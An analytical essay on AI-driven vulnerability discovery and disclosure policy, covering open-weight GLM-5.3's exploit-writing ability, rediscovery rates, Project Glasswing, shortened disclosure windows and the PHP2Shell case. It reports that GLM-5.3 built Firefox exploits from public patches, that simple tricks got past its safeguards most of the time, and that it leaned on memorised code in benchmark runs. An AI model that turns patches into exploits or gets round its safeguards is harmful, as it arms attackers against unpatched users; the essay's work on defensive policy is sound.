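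*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems had done on real software, found that open-weight models could discover and confirm flaws without human help. It inferred only from benchmarks that these models could also write patches unaided. On one benchmark, an open-weight model fixed 80 percent of the flaws, compared with 81 to 84 percent for two of OpenAI's models. The weaker evidence for patching may therefore reflect what people have tested rather than what the models can do.

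### How long the head start lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. That puts the release of the weights around August 28, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own head start for defenders was two weeks, less than a third of the 45 days CERT/CC allows for a single flaw.

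By then GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent), against 56 (13.7 percent) for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. The attempts came from ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw. According to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the test measures how well a model can develop a complete exploit. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well either model finds flaws.

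CAISI published its own assessment on September 17 and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. Fasano and colleagues also found its safeguards weak. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It could not do this with a private program it had never seen. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so this is more a reason to distrust scores in general than to think GLM-5.3 is far behind.

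Other estimates compare open and closed models more broadly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and CAISI found the same in its own tests. On longer simulated attacks, it was almost seven months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Lbath and colleagues compared benchmark scores and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first system to find flaws in real software unaided.

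| Comparison | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | almost 7 months |
| Barry, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software, most findings correct | 9.9 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software, findings as reliable as an expert's | 13.7 months |

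The delays on real software are longer partly because someone has to run an open model on the programs, check the findings and publish them. An attacker can use the model before anyone does that. The benchmark figures are therefore a safer guide to how much time defenders have, even though tests on real software are more realistic.

The average delay also hides sudden changes. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. Only weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own measurements, it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The company achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further rather than building a new model. A defender who had relied on Kimi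 K3's result would have expected more time.

Some of the ability to find software flaws was never scarce. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real flaws without help. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could find many of the same flaws without Mythos-class models. Mythos Preview was still an advance, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it improved most on attacks that take many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well within weeks, scoring 71.4 percent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent on AISI's hardest tasks, according to The Decoder. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so attackers could use it only through a company that could monitor them and cut them off.

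Attackers would therefore have got an ability like Mythos Preview's anyway, but about five months later. Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent, and nothing suggests that it would have kept the weights back had Anthropic published first. A developer may fairly count a rival release like this when judging what its own restraint achieves. As long as closed models stay ahead, each new one can give defenders another few months. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78 percent on ExploitBench.

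### How often two people find the same flaw

Attackers with a comparable model may still find different flaws from the ones defenders have fixed. The value of giving defenders a head start therefore depends on how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2005) judged whether anyone should look for flaws by how likely attackers are to rediscover them. Suppose that announcing a flaw along with its patch causes harm P, because attackers target people who are slow to install the patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, secret attacks cause harm S, and the flaw eventually becomes public and causes P as well. Let r be the chance that an attacker would find the flaw if honest researchers left it alone. Leaving it alone then causes r × (S + P) harm on average, while reporting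 it causes P, so reporting is worthwhile only if r × (S + P) is greater than P.

If secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, r has to be more than one half. If secret attacks do nine times as much harm as public ones, r has to be more than one tenth. Schneier's curve, on which the danger jumps once an easy exploit is public, suggests that public attacks often do more harm than secret ones, which would raise the threshold for r above one half.

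Rescorla thought r was small because, as in Anderson's program with a million rare flaws, people who search roughly at random will seldom find the same one. Hunting for flaws could still be worthwhile if it used up the supply, so he looked at reports of flaws in four operating systems. He found no clear sign that discoveries became rarer as the systems aged.

Andy Ozment, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, replied in 2005 that people do not search for flaws at random, because they use similar tools and look for the same kinds of mistake. He found that Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one independent finder for nearly 8 percent of flaws. The true share was probably higher, because attackers who find flaws do not ask for credit.

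Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) then examined the supply of flaws in *Milk or Wine*. They tracked OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security checks, over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. The decline was slow, since the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years. This result weakens Rescorla's argument as it applies to well-maintained software, but many programs get far less attention than OpenBSD.

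Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often a second party finds the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders found and published 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were rediscovered within a year.

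The studies counted different things. RAND's group had an interest in keeping flaws that others were unlikely to find, while Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular programs whose makers often pay for reports, which draws many people to the same code. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. The difference matters to a finder who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. At RAND's rate, the chance that someone else will publish the flaw in that time is about 1.4 percent. For Android, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the chance that someone else will find it at about 20 percent.

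Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for 2026. Anthropic's case for a head start depends on attackers' models finding many of the same flaws as defenders' models, but the AI companies have not given a figure. Lbath and colleagues, who collected more than 50,000 sources, still cite RAND's 5.7 percent. Anthropic could estimate the rate by running GLM-5.3 on the same versions of the programs that Glasswing's partners searched and counting how many of the same flaws it finds. It would have to exclude flaws that were already public when Z.ai trained the model.

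The records do not show that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly recorded flaws in 2026 was 2.3 times that of 2025 and was still rising in October. Where the researchers could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported six to eleven times as often as the year before. No honest searcher had reported these flaws in all that time, so their past rediscovery rate must have been very low. That rate may rise now that many people have models that can find such flaws.

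If AI made everyone's searching ten times faster, and each flaw remained equally likely to turn up per hour of searching, RAND's rediscovery rate would rise from 5.7 percent a year to about 44 percent. If attackers found flaws at these rates, then over a single year Rescorla's test would favor reporting a flaw at the original rate only if secret attacks did more than 16 times as much harm as public ones. At the higher rate, the threshold would fall to about 1.25 times. The factor of ten is invented, but it shows how faster searching could turn his argument against hunting for flaws into an argument for it.

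Publishing a flaw-finding model adds searchers, which helps raise the rate at which different people independently find the same flaw. As rediscovery becomes more common, defenders who search first are more likely to fix flaws that attackers would have used. But a flaw defenders have found but not yet patched also becomes more dangerous, because someone else is more likely to find it while they work on the patch.

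## Whether fixes reach users before attacks do

Finding flaws first helps defenders only if vendors write patches and users install them before attackers strike. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to measure how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. This supports Schneier's view that publicity pushes vendors to write patches.

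Publicity also speeds up attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015), compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more targets, but it did not change their total volume. The effect was stronger when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. Who gains from publication therefore depends on whether the faster patch reaches users before the earlier attack does.

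### What happened at firms with early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures what happened after Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It compares 13 large US firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from all its models, so none of them could join later. Other large firms may have joined in June 2026, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations.

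Before the launch, the Glasswing firms each disclosed about 29 flaws per month. Their disclosures then rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or some 36 more per firm per month, and disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose even more. The number of published flaws found by each firm's own security team rose from about 4 per month to 32, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

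The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. That comparison ends in May, before the steepest part of the rise, which partly explains why the figure is lower. The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and their government controls disclosure more tightly.

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. The Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, roughly as quickly as before or faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, did not slow down noticeably either. But these measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published, so a long queue could be forming undetected. Glasswing's partners found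 more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the 13 firms together published only about 470 more flaws a month than before.

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of flaws that attackers used within three months did not change, staying at about 6.5 of each month's disclosures.

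The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because more flaws are published. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them. An AI model then finds 1,000 more that no attacker knew about, and attackers ignore them. The share drops from 1.4 to 0.7 percent, but attackers are still using 14 flaws. The share of flaws that are zero-days falls almost automatically when more flaws are found by scanning code, because vendors learn of many zero-days by detecting an attack. If Glasswing had removed flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of exploited flaws should have fallen. It may still fall, since attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 exploits before Glasswing launched.

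More encouragingly, hundreds of extra disclosures did not bring a matching increase in attacks, even though the new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones. Public exploit code did keep pace with disclosures, though researchers wrote much of it as a demonstration. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If that is right, cheap AI could lead to more attacks by raising that capacity, and most of his data predate Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

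Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established because the program had only 13 firms. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and he has no data on whether users installed the patches. His study also tests restricted access, not open publication. Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so the results cannot show what they would have done with it.

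### Attacks that start from the patch

Attackers can find a flaw by studying its patch, but for complex software this used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches without help. The model also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

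By October an attacker no longer needed a restricted model to turn a public fix into an exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which the open model GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes repaired source code before it ships the update, so even people who install every update immediately are exposed in the meantime. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla describes the repairs as ordinary improvements, without mentioning the flaw.

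The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and it then worked alone. It had to pick out the security fixes, work out what they repaired and build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

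In one attempt, the flaw revealed by the fix let the model read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it had to add several more stages to the attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27 after the researchers reported it, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. The $1,000 also excludes preparation, as the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. A similar sum spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack.

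These costs would deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal group that expects to steal more than it spends. The group would still have to lure people to its page, as Lambert pointed out. GLM-5.3's safeguards would not have stopped the group. Ament and colleagues encountered no refusals, and in tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The Epoch researchers advised developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner. They made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

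### Why finders are shortening their windows

Silvanovich argues that it no longer makes sense for Project Zero to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details, because attackers can work them out from the patch almost immediately. She treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior." In her view, withholding the details gives vendors a false sense of secrecy. With few exceptions, Project Zero will therefore publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists.

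| Project Zero's rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 50 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until November 2026 | details on day 50 | day 80 | day 90 |
| From November 13, 2026 | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| From February 2, 2027 | day 60 | day 60 | day 60 |
| From January 3, 2028 | day 30 | day 30 | day 30 |

The first step restores the 2020 rule and gives users more time to install the patch when a vendor finishes early. The last step is much harsher. If a vendor needs 50 days, the details will be published 20 days before its patch is ready.

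Vendors told Project Zero that cutting its deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that they might put its reports ahead of more severe flaws from other finders, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero then phased in the change over more than a year. That partly answers the first objection, but the pressure to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws could grow as deadlines tighten.

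Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, according to Mosk's study. Vendors have met Project Zero's deadlines far more often, so they can move faster when a finder insists. It is less clear whether they can meet deadlines a third as long while handling many more reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

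Anthropic is shortening its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that AI can help write fixes and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company says it is already seeing more rediscovery. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full details, the kind of delay that Project Zero has just abandoned. If GLM-5.3 can rebuild an attack from a patch, this wait mainly holds back attackers who lack the money or patience to try.

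Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should change its disclosure window. Silvanovich gives every flaw the same window because severity does not change the chance that an attacker will find it. Severity does change how much damage an attacker can do, which is a reason to hurry the vendor. But publishing a severe flaw while it is unfixed also does more damage, so a shorter window is safer only if the vendor releases a patch within it.

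Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after open-source software. It promises to include a patch or a workaround with its reports where possible, and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. It has also found its own deadline hard to keep. In November, some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

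### The flaws of October 2026

The strain became public in October with a run of severe disclosures, nicknamed "Black October," that included flaws in PHP and the software-development platform GitLab. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to such incidents were overstretched, and took this as a sign that the system was working.

The PHP case, known as PHP2Shell, is the best documented. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used to run websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that the flaws could affect 70 percent of websites, and that researchers working with AI had turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. The 70 percent figure is best treated as an upper limit, because a site's risk can depend on how its server runs PHP.

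OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found one of the two flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. At least one flaw therefore had two honest finders before the patch came out, which fits Anthropic's remark about rediscovery. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI also said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

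Finding the flaws first did not guarantee that users would be protected before attacks began. The response took two months. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that Amazon's cloud business saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public but was unsure whether any had succeeded. Nothing published shows whether those attackers used AI. Syed and Khan also point out that installing the patch does not prove a server is safe, because an old copy of PHP may keep running until someone restarts it.

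OpenAI drew on this experience for a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, set out:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organizations get early notice so that they can prepare protections.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
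5. After the patch ships, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers have the final say over who hears early. The second stage can protect users who have not yet installed the patch. For example, a hosting company that knows about a flaw in advance can block attacks on thousands of websites without their owners doing anything. But every organization that hears early might leak the details, and OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." Under the plan, the group would reconsider its schedule if details leak or attacks begin. OpenAI did not specify how long the private period should last. A response as long as the one for PHP would need an exception under the 30-day windows that Anthropic and Project Zero are adopting.

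### When discovery outruns repair

Large companies and governments helped with October's flaws, but most projects have only their own programmers. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the flaws waiting to be fixed as a queue. If a program has U undiscovered flaws, each with a chance λ of being found in a given week, and AI makes the search k times faster, searchers find about k × λ × U flaws a week. A share θ of these needs fixing, so the backlog grows whenever θ × k × λ × U is greater than μ, the number of flaws the team can fix in a week.

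Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, searchers find 1 percent of those remaining each week, and 60 percent of the flaws they find need fixing. The team then has 6 flaws to fix in the first week and can fix 10. If AI triples the speed of the search, the team has 18 to fix, and its backlog grows by 8 that week. The backlog stops growing when about 560 undiscovered flaws are left, unless programmers add new flaws fast enough to keep the number above that. An overloaded team also gets worse at judging which reports matter, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones.

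Faghani then simulated attacks spreading through a network of 260 connected systems, using invented values throughout. He writes in his abstract that dividing a network into separate parts can limit the damage more than faster repair does, but his results for an eightfold increase in discovery showed the opposite. Doubling the speed of repair left a risk score of 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left a score of 0.83.

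The queue is the more useful part of the model, because the simulation assumes much of its conclusion. In the simulation, a flaw adds to the danger only after defenders have found it, so faster discovery can hardly help. This would be reasonable if attackers learned of flaws only from defenders, through leaks or patches. But if attackers search for themselves, the flaws that defenders have not found can be the most dangerous.

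### Flaws that take years to fix

Some flaws will take longer to fix than any of these disclosure windows allow. Anthropic will negotiate a separate schedule for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require changing a technical standard. Silvanovich says Project Zero will keep making rare exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

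Fixing a weakness in a widely used encryption method requires changing every product that uses it, including machines that their owners expected to run untouched for years. Products that exchange data have to change together. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, so replacing the method does not protect messages they have already collected.

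The usual terms of coordinated disclosure don't work when a weak cryptographic method will take years to replace. A 30-day deadline would give attackers the details years before most users could be safe, but complete silence would give nobody a reason to start replacing anything. A finder could announce which method is weak and keep the attack secret, but the people who have to pay for the replacement cannot check a warning that comes without evidence. Niels Ferguson ran into this problem with Intel's video encryption. Showing the details to a few independent cryptographers, who then vouch for the warning in public, would provide some evidence without publishing the attack.
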